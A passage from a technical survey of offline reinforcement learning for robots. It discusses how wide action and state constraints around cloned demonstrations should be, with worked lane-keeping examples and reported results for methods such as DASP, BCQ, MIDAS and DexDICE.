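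DOSER, a later method introduced in *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is more selective about which undemonstrated actions it discourages. It uses diffusion models to judge whether an action or state is familiar. It adds noise to the input, has the model restore it and measures the error, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs. DOSER encourages an undemonstrated action if the predicted next state is familiar and at least as valuable as the one that follows the best of ten demonstrated-looking actions. It pushes the estimated value of any other undemonstrated action towards the lowest possible value. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, especially when the data come from mediocre policies.

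*Action-Free Offline-to-Online RL via Discretised State Policies* (2026) trains a model without recorded actions to choose which state to aim for next. A second model learns during practice which action reaches that state. This method could use recordings such as videos, which show states but not commands, though the agent has to practise. State constraints can also apply to plans. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (Kobanda, Radji and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned classifier to keep intermediate goals within the data.

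### Newer methods for learning to return

SCAS no longer leads on the walking tasks. Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a robot needs to reach a region that the data cover well, not a particular recorded state. Their method, DASP, also starts from noisy states but rewards the policy for actions whose predicted results lie where the data are dense. The reward stops growing above a set density, so it doesn't push the policy toward the single most common state. One compact model predicts the next state and estimates its density.

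On 15 walking datasets, DASP averaged 89.0 points and SCAS averaged 76.3. In the mazes, they scored about the same, at 68.6 and 68.5. Part of the walking gap may come from tuning, because DASP used a different penalty weight for one of the three robots, while SCAS kept all its settings fixed. The comparison with SDC is less reliable because it reuses SDC's 2022 scores, including 48 and 30 on two datasets where Mao and colleagues got 95 and 79 when they re-ran SDC.

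Methods that do not train the policy to return to demonstrated states are also competitive. RORL, which trains a group of value networks to output similar values for slightly altered states, averaged 85.7 on the same walking datasets and 65.1 in the mazes.

The DASP paper also tests robots that an external force pushes out of the demonstrated states. These are the scores under the strongest pushes. OSR, from 2023, trains the policy to imitate the actions that an inverse model outputs in noisy states.

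| Robot | RORL | SDC | OSR | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 34 | 51 | 55 |
| Hopper | 82 | 76 | 95 | 90 |
| Walker2d | 72 | 65 | 89 | 89 |

DASP and OSR clearly outperformed RORL under pushes, although RORL had been close behind them without pushes. Training for return therefore seems to matter more under disturbances than you would expect from ordinary benchmark scores. DASP was no better than OSR overall, and the test did not include SCAS.

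### What noise in training can prepare a policy for

Once trained, a policy that returns to demonstrated states by itself takes no extra computation to run. The robot passes the current state through one network and executes the action it outputs. Unlike run-time correction, this requires no dynamics model, stored demonstrations or search on the robot. However, the policy does not signal when the robot has left the demonstrated states, so a robot that should stop when this happens still needs a separate detector.

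The training covers only small deviations. SCAS rescales each variable to a standard deviation of 1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. If a car's offset in the recordings has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the noise typically moves it by 0.3 millimetres. In the field test, the training noise typically moved the agent by less than a hundredth of a unit, but the agent started up to 1.5 units from the nearest data. For most of the way to the data, it must have depended on how the network happened to generalise, which may not work as well in a more complicated environment.

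In Mao and colleagues' maze tests, noise settings of 0.001 and 0.01 worked best, and a setting of 1 sharply reduced performance. One reason is that a very noisy state could have come from many different recorded states. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle 1 metre to its left or right. With about 1 metre of noise, a position directly in front of the obstacle could have come from either path, and a squared-error penalty pulls the policy towards the average of the two, which is straight ahead.

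The kind of noise also matters, because these methods disturb each variable independently, whereas a real push changes a car's position, heading and speed together. Independent noise can also produce impossible states, such as a robot hand whose fingers pass through the object it holds. With camera images, randomly changing the pixels does not reproduce the view from a metre further left. SDC and SCAS evaluate only the next state, so they can discourage a recovery that first passes through less familiar states.

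All of these corrections depend on the dynamics model's predictions at the edge of the data, where it has few or no examples. Mao and colleagues found that SCAS's performance improved as its model became more accurate and then levelled off. Predicting a single step from a slightly altered state keeps the errors small but does not supply missing information. Simchowitz and colleagues' two systems produce identical recordings but need opposite corrections, so a dynamics model fitted to those recordings cannot be used to determine which correction is right. Adding noise to the states does not help, because what happens next is still predicted by the model rather than observed.

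A robot could find out whether a correction works by trying it and observing the result. But as *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, offline reinforcement learning has traditionally treated the learned policy as final and does not include fixing errors through further interaction in its objective. A policy that learned the wrong correction will therefore repeat it each time it reaches the same state.

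## How wide should the constraints be?

With a narrow band, the agent keeps the demonstrator's faults because it can hardly depart from the cloned action, even where another action is clearly better. Widening the band lets the agent correct those faults, but also lets it act on value estimates that no recording supports.

Suppose that in one bend the best steering angle is 3 degrees to the right of the cloned one, and that the loss is the square of the distance from the best angle. Because of extrapolation error, the value network rates actions more highly the further right they are, even beyond 3 degrees. The agent therefore steers as far right as the band allows, and the band width alone decides how well it does:

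| Band width | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 degrees (plain cloning) | 9 |
| 1 degree | 4 |
| 3 degrees | 0 |
| 6 degrees | 9 |
| 10 degrees | 49 |

At 6 degrees the agent does no better than plain cloning, and at 10 degrees it does more than five times worse. The designer would do better to choose 3 degrees, but can't know that without already knowing the best action.

The state constraint has a width too, set by the threshold above which a state counts as demonstrated. Lowering the threshold admits poorly covered states, but raising it discards usable recordings and can leave the agent with no permitted move.

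### Widths in the lane example

When the system's behaviour is known, a designer can calculate the widths. Suppose drivers' recordings cover offsets of up to 0.4 metres either side of the lane centre, so the demonstrated state set is $|x|\le0.4$. As in the earlier lane example, the offset follows $x_{t+1}=\rho x_t+d_t$, where $d_t$ is the sideways shift caused by departing from the cloned action.

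If $\rho=0.9$, the cloned action removes a tenth of the offset at each step. From the edge of the set it brings the car to 0.36 metres, which leaves room for an outward departure of 4 centimetres. A fixed band therefore keeps the car inside only if

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;(1-\rho)\cdot0.4\;=\;0.04.$$

A car that starts in the centre and always deviates to the same side leaves the set on the 16th step if the band width is 5 centimetres, but never leaves it if the band width is 4 centimetres.

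The safe width is sensitive to $\rho$. If the true value is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the safe width falls from 4 centimetres to 2, and at $\rho=1$ no fixed width is safe. Disturbances also reduce the safe width. With $\rho=0.9$, a crosswind that can push the car 1 centimetre per step reduces it from 4 centimetres to 3.

A filter that looks at the current state can be more generous. It requires only that the next offset stay within the set, so the departure must satisfy

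$$-0.4-\rho x\;\le\;d\;\le\;0.4-\rho x.$$

For a car on the right-hand side of the lane, this gives the following limits in metres:

| Current offset | $\rho=0.9$ | $\rho=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 0.40 either way | up to 0.40 either way |
| 0.2 | up to 0.22 outward or 0.58 inward | up to 0.18 outward or 0.62 inward |
| 0.4 | up to 0.04 outward or 0.76 inward | between 0.04 and 0.84 inward |

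The fixed band has to suit the edge of the set, so with $\rho=0.9$ it is ten times narrower than necessary at the centre.

A departure of 40 centimetres from the centre is still a bad idea, because no driver ever moved sideways that far in a single step, so the estimated value of doing so is extrapolation. The filter doesn't prevent this, since it checks only where the car ends up. One reason to use both constraints is that the band guards against unreliable value estimates and the filter guards against leaving the set.

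### When the two constraints conflict

With $\rho=1.1$, the cloned action takes a car at the edge from 0.40 to 0.44 metres. To stay in the set, the agent must deviate inward from the cloned action by at least 4 centimetres. If the band width is 2 centimetres, no action satisfies both constraints.

A car can be bound to leave the set well before it reaches the edge. With a band width of 2 centimetres, the agent can reduce its offset only if $1.1x-0.02<x$, which requires $x$ to be below 0.2 metres. A car at 0.3 metres that steers inward as hard as the band permits still drifts outward and leaves the set on the eighth step. A filter that looks one step ahead doesn't detect the problem until that step, when no permitted action keeps the car in the set.

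In general, when $\rho$ is above 1, the largest set in which this band can hold the car is

$$|x|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho-1}.$$

Halving the band width to make the car safer also halves this set. The car becomes less safe, because the danger comes from the cloned policy and a narrower band keeps the agent closer to that policy.

The designer can widen the band, shrink the permitted state set to 20 centimetres either side, or let the state constraint override the band. A width of 4 centimetres would be too tight, because a car at the edge would need all of it at every step just to stay there. With 6 centimetres, the same car could get back to 0.38 metres in one step. The wider band also permits outward departures, so the agent still needs the filter.

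Giving the state constraint priority seems the best of these options when the direction back to the demonstrated states is known, because a conflict between the constraints is evidence that the cloned action is wrong there. Recordings alone do not always reveal that direction, as Simchowitz and colleagues showed with a pair of systems.

### Two experiments with BCQ's band

No formula gives the right width for real robots, so researchers have compared several. BCQ shifts each sampled action by at most $\Phi$ per component. Fujimoto and colleagues trained it on expert data with different values of $\Phi$. To collect this data, they trained 15 agents, kept the best five as experts and recorded a million transitions from each.

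Performance fell clearly as $\Phi$ grew, and the value estimates became less stable. With a wider band, the agent moved towards actions whose values it had overestimated. This is expected with expert data, where departing from the expert's actions offers little gain and the recordings contain few alternatives from which to learn the value of doing so. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest making $\Phi$ small enough to keep actions close to the generated ones, but large enough for the agent to learn from exploratory actions when the data contain them.

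The 2020 paper *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* tested this on noisier data with MBS-QL, which adds a state filter to BCQ. A second generative model scores how familiar each state is. If the next state scores below the 2nd percentile of recorded states, training counts its future value as zero, which makes the policy less likely to choose actions that lead there.

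The data were 100,000 transitions from Hopper, with 30 percent random actions and noise added to the rest, as in BCQ's earlier test with an imperfect demonstrator. MBS-QL's performance did not steadily rise or fall as the width $\Phi$ increased from 0.05 to 0.1 to 0.25, but it beat BCQ at each of the three widths. In the main comparison, which used 0.1 for MBS-QL and 0.05 for BCQ, BCQ found a good policy but lost it as training continued, while MBS-QL kept its policy.

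Noise in the data probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. Hopper's motor commands run from −1 to 1, and the noise in the 2020 data had a standard deviation of 0.3. Shifting a command by 0.25 therefore often produces one that the recordings contain, so the value network has examples from which to judge it. A noise-free expert gives the network only one command per state, so the data has no examples close to a command shifted by 0.25.

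The method probably explains another part. The state filter removes some of the inflated values that the policy could otherwise exploit under a wide band, so widening the band does less damage. MBS-QL also samples 100 candidate actions, while BCQ samples ten. Neither paper tests both methods on both kinds of data, so the results can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. Testing three widths on one simulated robot is also not enough to locate the best width.

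### Setting the threshold for states

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* also studies the width of the state constraint, in a simpler task where a cart balances a pole. Its method divides the continuous states into 10,000 cells and ignores the value of any state-action pair whose estimated probability in the data is below a threshold $b$. With $n$ recorded transitions, a designer who wants at least $n_0$ examples of a pair sets

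$$b=\frac{n_0}{n}.$$

For 10,000 transitions and ten examples, $b$ is 0.001.

The best threshold was generally lower when the policy that collected the data acted more randomly. The share of random actions ranged from 10 to 90 percent across datasets. Random actions spread the same number of recordings over more state-action pairs, so each pair becomes rarer, and a threshold that removed only unusual pairs from the less random data would remove much of the more random data.

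The paper's rule of thumb is to use the largest threshold that still keeps a significant fraction of the state-action pairs, though it doesn't specify how large that fraction should be. For continuous states, it recommends setting the threshold at a percentile of the estimated densities, such as the 2nd percentile used for Hopper, because a percentile adjusts to how spread out the data are.

It also describes a check that does not require running the robot. After training, the designer calculates the share of recorded states in which the new policy's action passes the filter. If the share is very low, the filter has discarded too much, and the designer retrains with a lower threshold. The check cannot detect a dangerously loose threshold, because a filter that accepts every action gets a perfect score.

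### Bounds on residual policies

Residual policies face the same choice. A common design computes

$$a=a_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{res}},$$

where $a_{\text{base}}$ is the cloned action and each component of the correction $a_{\text{res}}$ lies between −1 and 1. The bound $\lambda$ is then the band width for each component. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, give 0.1 as a typical value. In their basic set-up $\lambda$ is the only setting that changes from task to task, and they take its values from Policy Decorator, the earlier method that bounds its corrections.

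Policy Decorator's own rule is to set the bound close to the scale of the actions in the demonstrations. In practice this still leaves a wide range to search. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used Policy Decorator for comparison and list the bounds they tried:

| Simulated task | Type of cloned policy | Bounds tried |
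|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | mixture of bell curves | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Moving a can | mixture of bell curves | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Fitting a square nut | mixture of bell curves | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Moving a can | diffusion | 0.2, 0.5 |
| Fitting a square nut | diffusion | 0.05 |
| Kitchen chores | diffusion | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |

If commands run from −1 to 1, a bound of 0.05 around each cloned command makes 5 percent of the range available, and a bound of 0.5 makes half available. For the can task with a mixture policy, Dodeja and colleagues combined four bounds with three schedules for introducing the corrections, which makes up to twelve settings. Testing them in a simulator takes computing time, but on a physical robot, every bound that is too wide could break a gripper.

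A very small bound also has a less obvious drawback. The value network receives the sum of the cloned action and the correction as its input. If the cloned command is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, every permitted action lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and the network has to learn which of these nearly identical inputs is better. The signal that trains the correction shrinks too, because

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_{\text{res}}}=\lambda\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}.$$

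Halving the bound halves this signal unless the network becomes more sensitive to small differences.

Ma and colleagues addressed this with layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the numbers inside a network at each layer. In a simulated task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole from the side, layer normalisation roughly doubled how strongly the value estimate responded to the correction. Performance then stayed stable across all the bounds they tested, down to 0.05. Another kind of normalisation, which keeps the direction of each layer's input but discards its size, did much worse at 0.05.

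Combining layer normalisation with practice data from the unmodified cloned policy brought the robot to 90 percent success on the peg task about six times as fast as Policy Decorator did. So when learning fails at a small bound, better actions may already be inside the band, but the value network may not distinguish them from the other permitted actions. In that case, widening the band adds risk without addressing the cause. The evidence of stability across bounds comes from tasks where the cloned policy was already fairly competent, and a weak cloned policy may need larger corrections.

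### When demonstrations are few

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) study such a weak policy in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*. They fine-tune a large pretrained vision-language-action model on a single demonstration of a new task, freeze it and let the robot practise. They argue that a fixed bound on the correction can then put better actions out of reach. After one demonstration, the cloned action may be far from a good one, and the bound is equally tight in states where the policy is nearly right and in states where it is badly wrong.

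The MIDAS method removes the bound on how far the executed action can be from the cloned action. A small network takes the cloned action as an input and outputs the complete action to execute. Before it takes control, it learns to reproduce the cloned actions from the demonstration and 10,000 short action sequences executed by the cloned policy, which amount to at least 200 attempts in the simulated tasks. Afterwards, only the robot's ordinary command limits restrict the distance from the cloned action, which can differ from state to state.

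On ten long simulated manipulation tasks, the cloned policy succeeded in 33.5 percent of attempts on average, and MIDAS raised this to 91.2 percent. Two other methods stay close to what the cloned policy already does. Retraining the policy on its own successful attempts raised the average to 39.0 percent, while choosing the random noise from which it generates its actions left the average at 33.5 percent. This is fairly strong evidence that the cloned policy rarely or never produced the actions it needed, so selecting among its own actions could not help much.

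To measure how far MIDAS moved from the cloned policy, Kowshik and colleagues took 33 action samples per method at one critical moment of one task. Each sample contains ten consecutive commands of seven numbers, or 70 numbers. The smallest distance between MIDAS's samples and the cloned policy's was 4.54. For the two other methods it was 0.11 and 0.02. A correction limited to 0.1 in every component can move a sample by at most $0.1\sqrt{70}\approx0.84$. Moving it by 4.54 would require a limit of at least 0.54, which is more than any value in Dodeja and colleagues' search.

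The gripper may account for much of this distance, however. One of the seven numbers opens and closes it. If that command runs from −1 to 1, switching it in five of the ten steps produces a distance of $\sqrt{5\cdot2^2}\approx4.47$ by itself. MIDAS may have moved the arm almost as the cloned policy did and closed the gripper at a different time. A bound of 0.1 would still prevent this, but in that case the remedy would be to give the gripper a separate, wider bound and keep a narrow one for the arm.

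The paper does not compare MIDAS with the same method with a bound added, so the case against bounds is indirect. The rival method DICE-RL, which pulls the corrected action towards the cloned one unless the corrected action has a higher estimated value, averaged 89.3 percent on the same ten tasks. That is within the variation between training runs, so a selective pull towards the cloned policy did little harm there. Kowshik and colleagues also tested a constant pull towards successful past behaviour on one of these tasks, and it lowered performance.

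The argument against a narrow band also weakens with more demonstrations. The cloned policy succeeded in 56.3 percent of attempts with three demonstrations per task and in 78.1 percent with five. Because its actions are right more often, a narrow band around them excludes fewer useful alternatives.

### Widths that depend on uncertainty

A band can be narrow where the cloned policy is reliable and wide where it is not. Dodeja and colleagues implement an extreme version, in which the correction is either switched off or fully available:

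$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{base}} & \text{if } u(s)<\tau,\\ a_{\text{base}}+a_{\text{res}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $u(s)$ measures the cloned policy's uncertainty in state $s$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Two measures of uncertainty were tested. One is the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded state. The other is how much the actions of several trained cloned policies differ.

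The threshold falls during training according to

$$\tau=U\,e^{-t/D},$$

where $U$ is its starting value, $t$ counts the practice steps and $D$ sets the pace. With $D=200{,}000$, the threshold is down to 37 percent of its starting value after 200,000 steps and below 1 percent after a million. At first the robot corrects the cloned policy only in unfamiliar situations. By the end it can correct it everywhere, so its reliance on the cloned policy shrinks as the correction improves.

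In simulation, this method outperformed the alternatives on all three tasks with mixture policies. With diffusion policies, it did better on the kitchen and can tasks and roughly matched the best alternative on the nut task. Success usually dipped early in training, while the robot was still exploring. The comparison with Policy Decorator is not quite even, because the original learns corrections for several steps at a time, while Dodeja and colleagues' reimplementation learns them one step at a time.

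In their tests of the schedule, a constant threshold kept the robot from improving much on the cloned policy, and a threshold that fell to a minimum above zero ended with a lower success rate than one that fell to zero. Evidently the cloned policy had faults even in states where it was certain, and a permanent restriction preserved them. The pace of the decline mattered less. Values of $D$ between 300,000 and 500,000 gave similar results, though a much faster decline caused drops in performance from which the robot struggled to recover.

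The method assumes that a policy with low uncertainty is also correct. This assumption failed on two other kitchen datasets, which contained a lot of undirected play. When the method used distance to the data to measure uncertainty, it could not improve on the cloned policy. The robot was often in a familiar state, but what people had done in that state did not help with the task. Disagreement between policies worked better as a measure, probably because play data show many different actions in similar states, which tends to make separately trained policies differ.

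An uncertainty gate also does not restrict the direction of a correction. In the lane example with $\rho=0.9$, suppose the gate opens beyond 0.3 metres and permits corrections of 10 centimetres. A car at 0.35 metres that corrects outward moves to 0.415 metres and leaves the demonstrated set in one step. The gate therefore suits a robot that can tolerate such an attempt and learn from it, but not an offline agent.

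A declining threshold has a related limitation, since it no longer restricts the robot once it reaches zero. It makes training more orderly, but any limit that must hold afterward has to come from something else, such as a bound on the correction or an action filter.

### Choosing a width without trying unsafe ones

A practitioner can begin with a width of zero, which means running the cloned policy unmodified. Ma and colleagues collected 20,000 transitions this way before any correction took effect, and without such data the robot never learned the peg task. Adding random exploration to this stage did not help. Training the value network alone on these data before the correction started to learn did not help either, and often slowed learning. The benefit comes from the data, and collecting them is no riskier than running the cloned policy.

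If the car's offset in these runs usually shrinks by 5 to 15 percent per step, $\rho$ in the lane calculation lies between 0.85 and 0.95, and the safe width for a set of 40 centimetres lies between 2 and 6 centimetres. The cautious choice is 2 centimetres. If a departure of one degree moves the car by 2 centimetres per step, the band width is one degree. If the plausible range for $\rho$ includes 1, no fixed width is justified, and the agent needs a filter that takes the state into account. The designer should then use a model of the transitions to check that, for every state near the edge, the band contains an action that keeps the car inside the set.

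The recordings also limit the width. If drivers in similar situations differed by about half a degree, a one-degree band includes actions that few of them took, and the value estimates for those actions are less reliable. Using the smaller of the two widths keeps the band within the limits set by both the car's dynamics and the recordings. The designer has to measure the spread separately for each component and each distinct manoeuvre, so that the band does not include actions between those for passing an obstacle on the left and those for passing it on the right.

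A designer can detect some widths that are too large before the robot moves by checking the value estimates during training. If each step earns at most 1 point and $\gamma=0.99$, no state can be worth more than 100, so a higher estimate must be wrong. Instability is another warning sign. In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiment, value estimates became less stable as the band widened. Passing these checks doesn't show that a width is suitable, because estimates that are stable and within the possible range may still be wrong.

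After that, the designer can widen the band in stages. Kowshik and colleagues used a similar procedure for states. They moved the objects by up to 5 centimetres from their usual positions, then by up to 10 and 20, widening the range each time the robot succeeded in more than 60 percent of attempts. On a task with two coffee pots, success at 10 centimetres rose from 23 to 75 percent, about the same as with a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations. On a task with two food items, it rose only from 14 to 29 percent. These tests all took place in a simulator, and 60 percent would be far too low a threshold where a failed attempt could hurt someone.

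Much of the choice of width is still guesswork. Choosing the width with the highest estimated value offline tends to favour the widest band, because a wider band gives the agent more overestimated actions to choose from. The estimate of $\rho$ comes from states near the lane centre and may not hold at the edge, where the width matters most. Published numbers also transfer poorly, because a bound of 0.1 has a different effect on a motor command, a hand position and a sequence of ten actions.

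Testing each stage before widening the constraints further gives only limited assurance. If a robot completes 100 attempts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and that bound applies only to the band width and starting conditions tested.

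## What do the safety proofs guarantee?

Safety proofs for policies learned from demonstrations usually show that the agent stays inside a set of states and assume that the set is safe. The proof for Derivative-Free Recovery, for example, assumes that the estimated region contains no forbidden state, and Ahmed and colleagues aim to guarantee only that the robot's camera keeps a recognisable view of the goal. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) prove a result that sounds stronger. Under conditions they list, their method's ideal policy never takes an unsafe action.

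### Copying fast demonstrations within the limits of safe ones

Demonstrations that are both safe and fast are hard to collect from one person, so DexDICE uses one set from safe demonstrators, who follow the safety rules but may be slow, and another from fast demonstrators, who do the task well but may break the rules. A third, larger set of unlabelled recordings, which includes the first two, shows how actions change the state. The agent receives no rewards and cannot practise.

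The method works with a policy's *visitation distribution*, which gives the share of time the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less:

$$d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

If $d_F$, $d_S$ and $d_U$ are the distributions of the fast, safe and unlabelled recordings, DexDICE looks for the $d$ that solves

$$\min_d\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_F)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,a)=0\;\text{ whenever }\;d_S(s,a)=0.$$

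A further condition, the *flow condition*, requires $d$ to be a distribution that some policy can produce. The agent can spend time in a state only if it starts there or its earlier actions lead there.

The constraint covers both actions and states, because a state-action pair can be missing from the safe demonstrations either because the state was never visited or because the action was never taken there. Together with the flow condition, the constraint also requires that if the policy takes a permitted action, it has a permitted action in every state that may follow. The states that an exact solution visits therefore form a control-invariant set.

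Suppose drivers have three ways to pass a parked lorry. The last two columns compare DexDICE's constraint with a method that minimises the sum of the divergences from both sets, if we treat each manoeuvre as a single choice:

| Manoeuvre | Fast drivers | Safe drivers | Support constraint | Sum of divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lorry | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wide and fast | 36% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
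| Wide and slow | 4% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Both methods rule out the close pass, because no safe driver made it. The second method also copies much of the safe drivers' slowness. Seo and colleagues found the same difference on an 11-by-11 grid with unsafe squares, where they could compute exact solutions. The agent did worse with a divergence penalty when the safe demonstrators were slow, but it did well with the support constraint whether or not they were slow.

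The method works only if the task can be done using only pairs found in both sets, though no single recording has to be safe and fast throughout. If the sets share no pairs, every permitted policy has infinite divergence from the fast demonstrations, so the problem has no useful solution.

To obtain a policy, DexDICE gives each recorded pair a weight and then clones the unlabelled recordings with these weights. The weight is

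$$w(s,a)=\exp\!\Big(\gamma\,\mathbb E[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)+\log\frac{d_F(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}+\lambda\,\mathbb 1_S(s,a)-1\Big).$$

The learned function $\nu$ enforces the flow condition. The logarithm gives more weight to pairs that are common in the fast demonstrations. The indicator $\mathbb 1_S$ is 1 for permitted pairs and 0 for others, so the learned number $\lambda$ multiplies the weight of permitted pairs by $e^\lambda$.

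### Deciding which pairs count as safe

To estimate which pairs are permitted, DexDICE trains a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from the unlabelled recordings. With unlimited data, its output would be

$$C(s,a)=\frac{d_S(s,a)}{d_S(s,a)+d_U(s,a)}.$$

A pair that is equally common in both sets scores 0.5, and a pair that safe demonstrators never use scores 0. The unlabelled recordings contain plenty of harmless behaviour, so treating them all as unsafe would exaggerate the danger. DexDICE uses the classifier only to rank pairs.

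The designer then chooses $\kappa$, the share of safe demonstrations that may score below the threshold and be rejected. With $\kappa=0.01$ and 10,000 safe pairs, fewer than 100 of them are rejected. Any pair that scores at or above the threshold is permitted. A higher $\kappa$ raises the threshold and shrinks the permitted set.

### What the theorem assumes

Seo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy spends no time at all on unsafe pairs. The result requires the following:

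- Every pair that the safe demonstrators use is in fact safe.
- The pairs that set the threshold are independent random samples of the safe demonstrators' behaviour.
- With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the classifier's score is within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal score for every state-action pair.
- The policy visits only pairs that occur in the unlabelled recordings, and visits none of them more than a fixed number of times as often as those recordings do.
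- Except for a share $\kappa_0$ of borderline pairs, the safe demonstrators' pairs have ideal scores above a margin $\mu$, which is more than $2\varepsilon$.
- $\kappa$ is larger than $\kappa_0+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of safe pairs.
- The policy takes only actions that pass the threshold.

Here $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error, not the band width. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.04$ and $\mu=0.1$. The ideal score of an unsafe pair is 0, so its learned score is at most 0.04. The learned score of a safe pair that is not borderline is at least 0.06. The condition on $\kappa$ puts the threshold at 0.06 or higher, so no unsafe pair passes. This is why the theorem can guarantee zero unsafe visits, however long the policy runs. The probability $\delta$ accounts for the chance that the training data are unrepresentative.

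Several of these conditions are hard to meet or check. No test can show that a classifier is accurate for every possible pair, and it is likely to be least accurate where data are scarce. Seo and colleagues measured how reliably their classifier ranks safe pairs above unsafe ones on 11 simulated tasks, using a score where 1 means always and 0.5 is chance. Their scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 and beat four older methods, including the one-class support vector machine, on eight tasks. If the theorem's conditions held with $\kappa=0.01$, the score would be above 0.99. The labels may explain part of the shortfall, because they apply to whole recordings and an unsafe recording contains many harmless moments.

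The sample size is also a problem. For $\delta=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the last term alone of the condition on $\kappa$ requires more than 18,400 independent pairs. Seo and colleagues used ten safe recordings per task, which would have to average more than 1,840 steps to supply that many pairs. Even then, the pairs would not be independent, because successive steps of a recording are not. With $\kappa=0.2$, 47 independent pairs would be enough if there were no borderline pairs.

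The fourth condition also rules out drift, so the theorem does not cover a policy that reaches states absent from the recordings.

### The policy that actually runs

The last condition also fails, because weighted cloning produces a bell-curve policy, which gives every action some probability. Suppose that at every step the average steering angle is two standard deviations from the edge of the permitted range. Each sampled angle then has a 2.3 percent chance of crossing that edge, and the chance of at least one crossing in 100 steps is 90 percent. The average action can also lie outside the permitted set, for example when it falls between two permitted manoeuvres. In addition, for any finite $\lambda$, a forbidden pair that the fast demonstrators used keeps a weight above zero, so the policy still learns from it to some extent.

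Seo and colleagues therefore tested an action filter that projects each proposed action onto the permitted set. It changes the action in small steps that raise the classifier's score, and stops when the score reaches the threshold or the search runs out of steps. Averaged over six simulated tasks, the results were:

| | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Steps outside the permitted set | 14.88% | 0.88% |
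| Return (0 to 1) | 0.650 | 0.623 |
| Cost, as a share of the limit | 0.450 | 0.357 |

The effect on safety varied between tasks. On HalfCheetah, the share of steps outside the set fell from 38 percent to 0.07 percent, but the cost hardly changed, so most of those steps were apparently harmless. On Hopper, the cost fell by more than half, although it had varied widely between training runs.

Projection cannot always remove the remaining steps outside the set, because some states that the agent reaches have no permitted action, and the search may miss one that exists. With the exact set of safe pairs, the agent would always have a permitted action, because a safe demonstrator's action leads to a state where safe demonstrators also took some action. But if a state is rare in the safe demonstrations, all the actions recorded there may be among the 1 percent of pairs that the threshold rejects.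 Classifier errors and drift can also leave the agent without a permitted action. At a rate of 0.88 percent, a task of 1,000 steps still has about nine steps outside the set.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

Seo and colleagues tested DexDICE on 38 simulated tasks, which included steering simple vehicles around hazards, running below a speed limit and driving in traffic. Each method received ten safe and ten fast recordings along with the unlabelled data, and $\kappa$ was 0.01 throughout. The last column counts the tasks on which a method had the highest return of all methods that kept within the cost limit, including ties:

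| Method | Within the cost limit | Best safe method |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the fast demonstrations | 5 of 38 | 1 |
| Penalty for diverging from the safe demonstrations | 32 of 38 | 9 |
| TraC, with inferred labels | 29 of 38 | 9 |
| DexDICE | 31 of 38 | 19 |

TraC, an existing method, sorts recordings by their reward and cost, which it had to infer here. The divergence penalty stayed within the cost limit on one more task than DexDICE, so DexDICE's advantage is better performance with about the same safety. On the seven tasks where DexDICE exceeded the limit, its average cost was 7 to 100 percent over.

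These results do not test the theorem, because the benchmark counts a recording as safe if its total cost stays below a limit of 20, 40 or 80 points. If each unsafe step costs one point, a "safe" recording can contain dozens of unsafe steps. The first condition then fails, and DexDICE can be expected at most to keep the total cost low.

The choice of $\kappa$ mattered on some tasks. When Seo and colleagues chose the best of six values between 0.001 and 0.2 for each task, DexDICE stayed within the limit on 36 tasks. They chose these values using the test results, which a designer doesn't have before deployment. In a separate test on one task, performance was stable over much of this range but fell at the higher values, where the permitted set became too small. DexDICE also performed poorly with only two safe recordings.

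For the physical test, one operator used a joystick to steer a wheeled robot past two obstacles to a goal. Ten of the 114 recordings were deliberately cautious and ten deliberately aggressive. A violation meant coming within 65 centimetres of an obstacle, just over the robot's radius of 62 centimetres. The method with the divergence penalty was a variant that clones from all the recordings instead of only the safe ones. In simulation, this variant met the cost limit on only 12 of the 38 tasks.

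| Method | Reached the goal | Time to goal | Time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the cautious runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| Penalty for diverging from the cautious runs | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.7% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

The policy cloned from cautious runs still came too close to the obstacles, so safe demonstrations alone were not enough to make it safe. DexDICE was more than twice as fast and had no violations. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and the difference between eight and ten successes could easily be due to chance. For this test, Seo and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.2, much stricter than in simulation, and checked the policies in a simulator first.

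### Why a filter added after training can trap the agent

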